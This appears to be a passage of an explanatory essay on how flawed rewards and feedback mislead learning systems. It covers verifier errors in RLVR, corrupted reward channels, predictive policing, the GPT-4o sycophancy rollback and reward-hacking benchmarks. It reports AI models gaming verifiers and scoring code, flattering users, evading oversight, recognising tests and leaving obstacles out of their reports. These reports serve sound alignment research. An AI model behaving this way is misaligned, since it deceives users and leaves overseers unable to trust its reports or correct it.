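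Zhang argues that training mostly kept existing mistakes instead of teaching new ones. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of faulty program, and the share of wrong programs earning reward did not grow over the run. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they receive the same reward, so training does not steer the model toward either. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Zhang leaves open the possibility that a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit gaps in the checks.

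A quick check before training predicted which problems would have more errors. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 answers to each problem and noted which answers passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On problems flagged this way, 45.9 per cent of the programs that later earned reward failed the larger set, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others.

But a program could fail the larger set without being wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and judged 47.57 per cent of them to be wrong. In the remaining cases, some of the newer tests were faulty, and others used inputs that were invalid for the problem. Even with a hundred tests per problem, a person still had to decide what each problem required. The estimated share of wrong programs started at nearly 69 per cent and fell as a human adjudicator approved further exceptions.

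### Which errors do the damage

Verifiers can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each error its own rate and correct for both. False negatives occur even in mathematics. A program that compares answers as text will reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the answer key lists (6 − e²)/(6e²), though the two are equal.

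The most encouraging evidence on errors comes from Plesner and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted the verifier. In their main experiment, they took all of a model's answers to one problem and, with a fixed probability, swapped every pass and fail in the test results. At error rates up to 20 per cent, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without errors. It was about two points lower at 30 per cent and substantially lower at 40 per cent.

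This is less surprising given that, at a 20 per cent error rate, four groups in five push the model in the right direction and one pushes it in the opposite direction, which leaves 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the original signal on average. The model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. The pushes cancel only when the error rate reaches 50 per cent.

The title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* slightly overstates what the experiment supports. With only 90 test problems, the true loss at 20 per cent could be as large as 2.9 points. The pattern of errors also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for individual answers at a rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 0.864, against 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate. Most importantly, they drew new errors each time the model was given a problem, so a wrong answer that was accepted once would usually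 be rejected the next time. Real tests repeat the same errors, and the researchers say they did not test persistent blind spots of this kind.

Kazuki Egashira and colleagues planted repeated errors in arithmetic problems. According to Zhang, they found that systematic false positives could leave a model stuck at a mediocre level or make its performance collapse, and that the overall error rate did not predict which. Yet Zhang's own tests also made repeated errors, and these did little harm. The difference may depend on whether the errors reward a trick worth learning. Listing the trains is such a trick, because it works on every puzzle. In Zhang's largest recurring group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was nothing in particular to imitate.

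### An experiment with the true score in view

Most of these studies judge a flawed verifier by a better but still imperfect one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score can be computed. A security policy decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's request, such as sending a file to an outside address, and a language model must name the facts behind the decision. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which facts mattered for each one. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact one scored every answer without affecting the training.

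One flawed verifier checked only whether the facts a model cited were enough to force the decision. If three facts suffice and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its answer gets full marks. The exact score also counts relevance. It takes the harmonic mean of the share of necessary facts cited (1) and the share of citations that are relevant (3/8), which is about 0.55. Training on the flawed verifier taught the model to cite unnecessary facts. By the end of one run, the flawed verifier's score was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

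Another verifier checked only whether the model had stated the decision correctly, the kind of final-answer check that RLVR normally uses. The model almost always got this right, so whole groups of answers received the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A verifier that used an outdated copy of the policy did no measurable harm. It scored many answers wrongly but mostly ranked them correctly, and the algorithm learns from the ranking.

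For a given amount of misranking that reached training, verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too strictly. An over-generous verifier rewards a bad habit that the model can develop, whereas an over-strict one mostly leaves good answers unrewarded. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore advise designers to err toward strictness. When they repeated the work with different software and a second model, generosity again looked worse, but the size of the difference was very uncertain. The damage from padding was also much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and they could not explain why. They also mention a study by Ryo Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more harm than random false positives. Strictness therefore seems a sensible default when the model can learn to exploit a verifier's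 errors, but less clearly so when the errors are random.

Removing the verifier's errors may not be enough. In *Procedure without Judgment*, a related study by several of the same researchers (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a small model could query the policy up to 30 times before naming the smallest set of facts that forced a decision. Reinforcement learning with an exact reward raised its accuracy on new cases by only 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The model did change its method. It stopped trying out altered requests and spent all its queries checking candidate answers. The result is modest, since training lasted only 25 steps, but it suggests that an exact measure of success can show designers whether a model has improved and may still be a poor training signal.

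### Rubrics scored by a model

Many tasks have no answer key. In fields such as finance and law, developers have extended RLVR to such tasks by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to score each output. The support-desk company could do the same, with criteria such as "names the likely cause of the fault" and "gives the customer a next step". Customers could then object if a criterion was missing. But a rubric's scores depend on a model's judgement, even though they look as definite as test results.

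How much this matters depends on the model doing the scoring. Plesner and colleagues replaced their software tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, fairly close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked early at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. In the access-control experiments, a model trained with a language-model judge did about as well as one trained on the exact score. These are single runs, but they suggest that a good judge can be an adequate substitute, and that rising scores from a judge don't show that the judge is good.

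A more accurate judge cannot fix a bad rubric. If the company's only criterion is that a reply name the likely cause, even a perfectly accurate judge will have to award the point to a reply that lists nine possible causes, which is the padding problem again. Adding a criterion against irrelevant causes would help, but someone would have to decide how many points it is worth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues, separates failures of the judge from failures of the rubric's design. Zhang cites its finding that models exploited rubrics more as training went on, whereas exploitation stayed flat in Zhang's own short runs on code.

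### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, presents evidence that learning to cheat on a task can also lead a model to misbehave outside it. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had actually used and that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, for instance by cooperating with people who had harmful aims and by evading human oversight.

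After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks by itself. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came from learning to do something the model had been taught was wrong, rather than from the reward for a wrong answer itself.

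That may be why weak tests don't necessarily have the same effect. The faulty programs that earned reward in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, and a search found no signs of deliberate tricks. Zhang did not test for wider misbehaviour, so the connection remains a guess. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model the knowledge of how to cheat, so their study is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

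### Why the training record cannot reveal the error

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses why a company can miss such problems even if it watches the rewards. Suppose that early in training, out of every 100 answers, 50 are correct, 10 are wrong but accepted, and 40 are rejected. Later, 45 are correct, 30 are wrong but accepted, and 25 are rejected. The average reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.75 although fewer answers are correct, because the verifier gives wrong answers it accepts the same reward as correct ones.

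Their model assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. In it, reward hacking begins when the growing share of wrong answers among those accepted lowers overall correctness more than the rise in acceptance increases it. Reward hacking can then lead to more reward hacking, because accepted errors make up a growing share of the answers that training reinforces.

Moya and colleagues then prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same marks in both, training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same records. Extra logging therefore can't help anyone distinguish the two cases, and no automatic correction based on those records is guaranteed to suppress the wrong answers without also suppressing right ones. Both tasks require information about correctness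 from another source.

Some of that information is available before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many unusual outputs to see what it wrongly accepts. A verifier might, for example, treat printed text as evidence that a program works. Zhang's 16 trial answers per problem serve a similar purpose. But such checks sample what a model might do before training changes it, and the model may later find something nobody tried.

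Moya and colleagues therefore recommend audits during training, in which someone determines whether a sample of accepted answers is actually correct. They derive a way to use the results to make accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common, as long as the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's effect on training. The method worked in their experiments, including one with a language model, even though only some of the answers were audited. The support-desk company's phone calls to customers were an audit of this kind. A company training a model to write software would need an equivalent, perhaps a programmer who reads a few dozen accepted solutions each week without first looking at the test results.

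## Whether feedback corrects a wrong objective

Suppose the programmer who reads accepted solutions each week finds that a third of them are wrong. The training algorithm will keep rewarding whatever passes the tests until somebody rewrites the tests. A learning system therefore has two feedback loops. In the policy update, the algorithm changes the system's behaviour to earn more reward. In objective revision, people look at the results and change the reward itself. The policy update can run thousands of times a day without anyone's help, but revision happens only if a person notices a fault and has the authority to fix it.

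### What feedback is good for

In her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued that a model will keep producing the same errors if its makers never check it against results. For example, the public school system in Washington, D.C., scored teachers by the change in their pupils' test results and dismissed those with low scores, but had no way to learn that it had dismissed a good teacher. By contrast, if Amazon began recommending lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would fall and its engineers would adjust the software until clicks recovered.

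Reinforcement learning seems to meet O'Neil's demand better than most methods, because the system learns from the result of every action. This feedback corrects many mistaken beliefs about how to reach a goal. If the support desk's designers wrongly assume that customers want long replies, the agent can learn that short ones close more tickets, even without the designers realizing they were wrong.

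But the Amazon example works because clicks measure fairly closely what Amazon wants to know about its recommendations. In Washington, the test scores themselves were in doubt. Sarah Wysocki, a dismissed teacher, suspected that someone had inflated her pupils' scores from the year before, which made an honest result look like a decline. If she was right, retraining the model on more such scores would have repeated the injustice. O'Neil's argument therefore supports checking a system against the intended outcome, and a policy update does that only if the reward already measures that outcome.

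### Why a policy update cannot find a wrong reward

A thermostat whose thermometer reads three degrees too high will keep a room three degrees too cold. Checking the temperature more often won't help, because every reading has the same error. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They distinguish the true reward from the observed reward, the number the learning system receives. A "corruption function" turns the true reward into the observed one, and its effect can differ from state to state. It can represent a software bug, a deceived supervisor or a badly chosen proxy.

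In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Suppose, to simplify, that the robot can either stand in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or bake cakes, where it reads 0. Either both readings are right, or both are wrong and baking is worth 1 while showering is worth 0. A robot that spends a share f of its time in the shower earns an average true reward of f in the first case and 1 − f in the second. If it always showers, it earns either 1 or 0, but if it divides its time equally, it earns 0.5 in both cases, which is the most any policy can guarantee.

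The sensor readings are identical in the two worlds, so the robot cannot learn from further experience which one it is in. People know that showers damage electronics and that the owner wanted cakes, but neither fact is in the reward. Everitt and colleagues extend this argument to any number of states. If every kind of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy, where loss is measured against a system that knows the true reward.

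It may be unrealistic to assume that every kind of corruption is possible, so Everitt and colleagues made the problem much easier. They assumed that only a few states have false readings, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states are truly rewarding. Even a more careful agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true one, can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states open to corruption, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step. After exploring, it settles on the state whose reading looks best, which may be one of the few false ones.

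A model can have good evidence about the intended outcome while training continues to reward something else. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. When asked, the models recognised that users did not want this and disavowed cheating. METR concluded that misunderstanding the task was not the cause.

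### Which additions help

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it never gets evidence that the reading in the shower is false. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem can become solvable if the system can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. They call this decoupled feedback.

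"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) proves that a system can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from somewhere its designers know to be reliable, such as a laboratory, or from enough places to outvote the false readings. If at most q places give false readings, observations from more than 2q places are enough. With one unreliable place, for example, the system needs observations from three places, because at least two must be right.

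Careful human evaluations can satisfy the first condition of this result if people make them under controlled circumstances. Stories and other descriptions of human life help with the second, because they can come from many places and describe many situations. Watching what a person does is less reliable, since her actions mostly reveal the value of situations she can reach from where she is. If the system also misperceives her actions in one particular place, it may infer that she wants to stay there. Everitt and colleagues expect systems that combine several sources to be the safest.

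For the support desk, the monthly phone calls provide this kind of outside evidence. Three dashboards that all draw on the ticket software would count as only one observation, because they would all repeat its error and a majority vote among them would still be wrong.

When no other evidence is available, a designer can use a "quantilising" agent, which picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold instead of going to the highest. If the shower gives the only false reading among hundreds above the threshold, the robot will probably choose something useful. Under the easier assumptions, the average loss is at most 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt, and 0.19 when one in a hundred is. The method limits the loss but doesn't identify the corrupt states, and Everitt and colleagues describe their general version as unsuitable for practical use.

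All these remedies depend on people knowing either a place that is reliable or a limit on how much of the evidence is false. People cannot learn this from the reward itself. Moya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about automatic verifiers, and add that knowing some accepted answers are wrong does not reveal which ones.

### When a system produces its own evidence

Feedback can also mislead when every individual observation is accurate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police officers. Officers go where the software predicts crime, and the software retrains on what they record there. These systems are not usually reinforcement learning, but Ensign and colleagues analyse them with a mathematical model also used in that field.

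In a simple example, two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 past crimes in district A and 40 in district B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. The software sends officers in proportion to these records, so about 60 of every 100 patrols go to A and 40 to B. If half the patrols in each district find a crime, officers record 30 new crimes in A and 20 in B. These 50 new records are accurate, but they bring the totals to 90 and 60, so A still has 60 per cent of the recorded crime rather than half.

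Chance will move the share around a little. Ensign and colleagues show that, in the long run, it settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting records. Starting from 60 and 40, it will usually settle between 50 and 70 per cent. Starting from 6 and 4, it could easily end up anywhere from 30 to 86 per cent. As records accumulate, the software's estimate becomes steadier but no more accurate. Sending officers to a randomly chosen district each day would have revealed that the two were equal.

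If crime rates differ even slightly, the model predicts a worse outcome. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B. An even-handed system would send about 52 per cent of patrols to B, but under the feedback loop B's share eventually approaches 100 per cent, because each extra discovery there attracts more patrols, which make more discoveries.

This drift can take a very long time, though. If each district starts with 50 records and the system keeps all of them, a rough calculation from the model suggests that B would receive 90 per cent of patrols only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. The drift is faster when the difference in crime is larger or the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland using historical police records and estimates of drug use. Each record had a 1 per cent chance of being discarded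 per round. One area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days the system was sending nearly all of them there.

Crime reports from residents can correct part of the error, since people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the example with equal crime, adding these reports would bring the shares back to 50–50 in the long run, as long as residents of both districts report crime at the same rate. For the two Oakland areas, the paper's formula gives a share of about 60 per cent when reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, which is still wrong but much closer to 56.7 than to 100. Ensign and colleagues suspect that this result makes the system look better than it is, because it assumes that reports follow the true crime rate.

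Their remedy is to discard discoveries in proportion to how often police visit. In the example, the system would drop 60 per cent of the 30 discoveries in A and 40 per cent of the 20 in B, leaving 12 from each. The records would then be 72 for A and 52 for B, and A's share would fall to 58 per cent and continue towards 50. Counting discoveries per patrol shows the same thing more simply, since 30 in 60 patrols is the same rate as 20 in 40.

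Ensign and colleagues also tried this remedy on a copy of PredPol, a commercial system, without changing the software. In 300 simulated year-long runs, the predictions remained noisy but moved around the correct ratio. The remedy works only if the crimes officers discover reflect the true rate. If officers overlook offences in one district that they would record in the other, dropping records in proportion to patrols cannot restore the missing records.

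An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would avoid some of this, because it deliberately tries actions that do not currently look best. But it would only learn more accurately where officers find crimes. The city would still have to decide whether the objective should be more discoveries or safer streets, because it cannot learn that from any pattern of patrols.

### When retraining settles down

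A forecast can also change the thing it forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it expects to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the forecast partly fulfils itself. They call such predictions "performative". Traffic forecasts and recommendations can have similar effects. Gilbert and colleagues say that an app's suggested short cut filled suburban streets in Los Gatos, California, with cars, which they call exogenous feedback.

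Companies usually respond by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this retraining stops changing the model. A model is **performatively stable** if retraining it on the data that results from its own use produces the same model again. It is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a smaller error when each is measured on the data that results from its own use.

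Their coin-flipping example, adapted to lending, shows the difference. Suppose a bank divides applicants into a riskier group and a safer one. If it charged everyone the same interest rate, 60 per cent of the riskier group and 40 per cent of the safer group would default. (These figures are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) Once the bank sets interest rates from its forecasts, a group's true default rate rises by 3 percentage points for every 10 points its forecast is above 50 per cent, and falls by 3 for every 10 points below.

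The bank first forecasts that 60 per cent of the riskier group will default, and 63 per cent do. It retrains and forecasts 63 per cent, and 63.9 per cent default. Each correction is three-tenths the size of the last, so the forecast settles at about 64.3 per cent, which matches the share that then defaults. The bank's forecasts are now accurate, and retraining no longer changes them. But part of the default risk comes from the interest rates the bank sets based on those forecasts.

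Retraining converges in this case because borrowers respond fairly weakly. If every correction led to a larger one, the forecasts would never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and the measure of error is smooth and curved enough to have a single minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

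A forecast of 75 per cent would score better than the stable forecast on the bank's own measure, the average squared error. It would push the true default rate up to 67.5 per cent, leaving the forecast 7.5 points too high, but the group would behave more predictably, and the average squared error would fall from 0.230 to 0.225. The safer group's default rate would move in the opposite direction, from 35.7 to 32.5 per cent. The bank therefore gets the lowest error by overstating the difference between the two groups, which drives them further apart.

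Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. In the loan example, the gap nearly disappears if borrowers barely react to the forecast. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, emphasise that the two can also be far apart, and develop ways to search for the optimal model directly. Such a search would help a bank whose goal is the lowest possible error, but it might make matters worse for borrowers. A reinforcement learning system rewarded for accuracy would have the same incentive, since its reward depends on outcomes that its own forecasts bring about.

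When retraining stops changing a model, this is better evidence that the model and the people it affects have adjusted to each other than that the model has learned what it needed to, as a manager could easily assume. To judge whether the result is good, the bank would need to compare it with what happens under a different policy, for example by offering some riskier applicants the ordinary rate.

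### How OpenAI corrected GPT-4o

People can still revise an objective themselves. A well-documented attempt began in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

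According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what the model remembered about each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably increased it further because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

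A small additional weight can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If w is the weight on the votes and 1 − w the weight on the main signal, honesty earns more reward only when

0.2 × (1 − w) > 0.6 × w,

which means that w must be below 0.25. At a weight of 0.2 the model learns honesty, and at 0.3 it learns flattery. In both cases the policy update does its job.

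OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also compared the reactions of a small number of users who had the new model with those of other users, and the people with the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

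The trial with users could not have settled the question because, like the new reward, it relied on people's reactions to replies that might be flattering them. OpenAI had the same problem as the robot in Everitt and colleagues' example, which judges the shower by a reward signal that the shower corrupts. The testers were in a better position because their job was to judge the model's behaviour, not to enjoy the conversation.

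The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model's absurd praise online. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback replaced the policy but did not in itself repair the reward. OpenAI said it would also change its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In August 2025, the company reported that its next model, GPT-5, was substantially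 less sycophantic. This is its own assessment of its product, but it is consistent with a correction that went beyond the rollback.

### Anthropic's pause

People can also pause policy updates while they look for faults. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a review of its own safety work, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment here is a set of tasks and the means of scoring them, so a flaw in one can teach a model bad habits for as long as training continues.

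A pause stops a suspect reward from shaping the model and gives people time to inspect the reward, but it does not identify the flaw or undo what the model has already learned. Anthropic also decided which environments counted as higher-risk, and it could base that decision only on risks it already suspected. Still, a company gives up something of value when it suspends part of its training, so the pause is more convincing than a statement of concern.

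### Gray Swan's comparison

If developers can correct faults like these, their models should cheat less. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan released its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which follows a report by TechCrunch, gives these rates:

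| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The test's 25 scenarios are enough to separate the top of this table from the bottom but not to rank the leaders. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, so a single scenario could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not for the difference between 4.1 and 50.9 per cent.

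Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it has commercial ties to companies it ranks. It says in *Research-First AI Security* that it supplies testing to the laboratories that build the most advanced models, and it has listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations that trust it. Nvidia, whose models were among the worst for reward hacking, helped it develop 12 safety tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* counts these among the tracker's 17, while Albeu describes them as still in preparation. These ties do not obviously explain the results, since Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly even though Google DeepMind is on Gray Swan's list. But a laboratory that pays for testing before release may have had practice on similar scenarios.

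The wide spread does count against the idea that current training methods inevitably produce high rates of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also found a wide spread when it gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one in 13.9 per cent of cases. The rates varied sharply with how developers had trained their models after the initial stage. Since an Anthropic model did well on both tests, its low rate on Gray Swan's is less likely to be an accident of those 25 scenarios.

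Neither comparison shows how a developer achieved a low rate of cheating. The developer may have fixed the rewards that had reinforced cheating. It may instead have left them unchanged and trained the model separately to refuse shortcuts, in which case the objective is still wrong and later training could bring the cheating back. Or the model may have learned to recognise tests and avoid cheating during them.

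There is some reason to take that last possibility seriously. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" and was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's earlier *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that special training had cut the rate at which its o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but warned that the improvement might partly reflect a better ability to recognise tests. That study did not measure reward hacking, but the same doubt applies to the 0.8 per cent.

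So the comparison shows that developers can greatly reduce cheating on a test, but not whether they have corrected the fault in ordinary use. That evidence would have to come from work the model does not treat as a test, such as an audit of jobs it has already finished for customers. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". If it does, developers will aim to do well on its scenarios, and Gray Swan will have to keep replacing them with ones that developers have not seen.

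### Why some corrections worked

Corrections worked where people had evidence unaffected by the reward and could act on it. In the policing model, this evidence came from residents' reports and the log of officers' locations. At OpenAI, it came first from expert testers and then from public complaints. OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts before the release but overruled them, so evidence alone was not enough. Days after the release, OpenAI could act quickly because the complaints were hard to dismiss, it controlled every copy of the model in ChatGPT, and it had kept the previous version.

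Some of these advantages are easy to arrange beforehand. The support-desk company could keep last month's agent ready to restore, and decide before each update how far the share of solved problems in the phone calls may fall before it restores that agent. Without a limit set in advance, the manager who approved the update would have to weigh a few disappointing calls against a dashboard full of closed tickets, much as OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against its favourable numbers.

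Other systems offer fewer chances to recover. A bank can withdraw its forecasts, but it cannot undo the defaults that its interest rates helped to cause. Nor can a police department undo the extra searches and arrests in district A by correcting its records. In such cases, people need to look for contrary evidence early, when there are few complaints to prompt them.

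## Whether a recorded objective makes anyone answer for results

If the support-desk company breaks its own rule about when to restore last month's agent, its customers will probably never find out, because they don't know the rule exists. A written objective helps people outside a company only if they can read it and question someone who must answer. European law has begun to require some developers to record what their systems optimise. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code and the formula that rank its posts, though no law required it to. These cases differ in who could read the objective, who had to explain it and what happened next.

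### What the AI Act asks developers to write down

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the developer of a high-risk system must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. Annex XI uses almost the same words for general-purpose models.

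A developer could answer vaguely or in detail. If a company trained a hiring tool on recruiters' ratings, "finding suitable candidates" would be accurate but give a regulator almost no information. A fuller answer would include the instructions the company gave the recruiters, how it combined their ratings, and how much accuracy the tool sacrifices to save recruiters time. Neither annex mentions a reward function or a discount factor, so how much developers have to disclose depends largely on which answers regulators accept.

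Other parts of Annex IV require information that companies often leave unrecorded. The developer has to give the reasons for its main design choices, explain why its performance metrics suit the system, and list the unintended outcomes it can foresee. It also has to describe relevant changes over the system's life, much like the changelog in a Reward Report. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. When many people have worked on a system, a signature at least identifies someone who vouched for the tests, though perhaps not whoever chose the objective.

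The annex also covers trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions a developer adopts to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. An employer's choice between filling posts quickly and reading each application carefully would not obviously count. A regulator could still ask about that choice under the clause on parameters.

### Who receives the documents, and from when

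According to Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*, the Annex IV file is mainly meant to show that a system complies with the Act and to inform national authorities and the organisations that use the system. Rejected applicants are not among its intended readers. The file is also central to the assessment a high-risk system must pass.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Until then, a company that sells hiring software in Europe does not have to record the software's objective under this part of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that other high-risk deadlines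 have moved to 2028.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives three groups different information. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the full technical file, including the part about what the model optimises, but must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive enough to understand its capabilities and limits, subject to protection for trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training material but has no right under the Act to learn what the developer rewarded the model for.

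Developers of open-source models don't have to keep the technical file if they publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. None of that information reveals the objective, so someone who downloads the weights still can't tell whether raters preferred short answers to careful ones. For these models, the law accepts openness about the finished product as a substitute for an account of what the developer was aiming at.

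The support desk falls largely outside these rules. Answering customers' questions is probably not a high-risk use, so the company would not have to produce an Annex IV file. If it built its agent on another company's model, that company might have to explain to the AI Office what the model optimises. But that explanation would not cover the penalty of 0.10 a minute, which the support-desk company set itself and which made ignoring customers the better policy.

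### What platforms must tell their users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, takes nearly the opposite approach for recommender systems. Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to explain the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways of ordering posts, it must let users switch between them easily.

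This disclosure is public, but it can be brief, and Article 27 doesn't mention numerical weights. A platform could write that it prioritizes posts you are likely to reply to, because replies show interest, without saying whether a reply counts twice or fifty times as much as a like. Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter users suggests that such a difference matters, since ranking by predicted engagement produced angrier posts than a chronological list did.

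Freshfields lists further duties for very large platforms: a risk assessment that covers their algorithms, an annual third-party audit, a recommender option that does not rely on profiling, and data access for regulators and approved researchers. These duties do more for accountability than the published list of parameters, because auditors and researchers can check a platform's description of its system against how the system behaves.

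### Twitter's formula in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that the most important disclosure was a formula that was not in the code. For each tweet, Twitter's models predicted how likely a user was to like it, retweet it, reply to it and so on. The formula multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. Tweets with higher totals appeared higher in the feed. Engineers changed the weights too often to keep them in the code, so Twitter published them separately. Narayanan believed that no major platform had released such a formula before.

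*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes a platform's predictions of how users will react from the weights, which express the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. The weights do much the same job as those in a reward, although this is not reinforcement learning. A critic can object to the weights even if every prediction is accurate.

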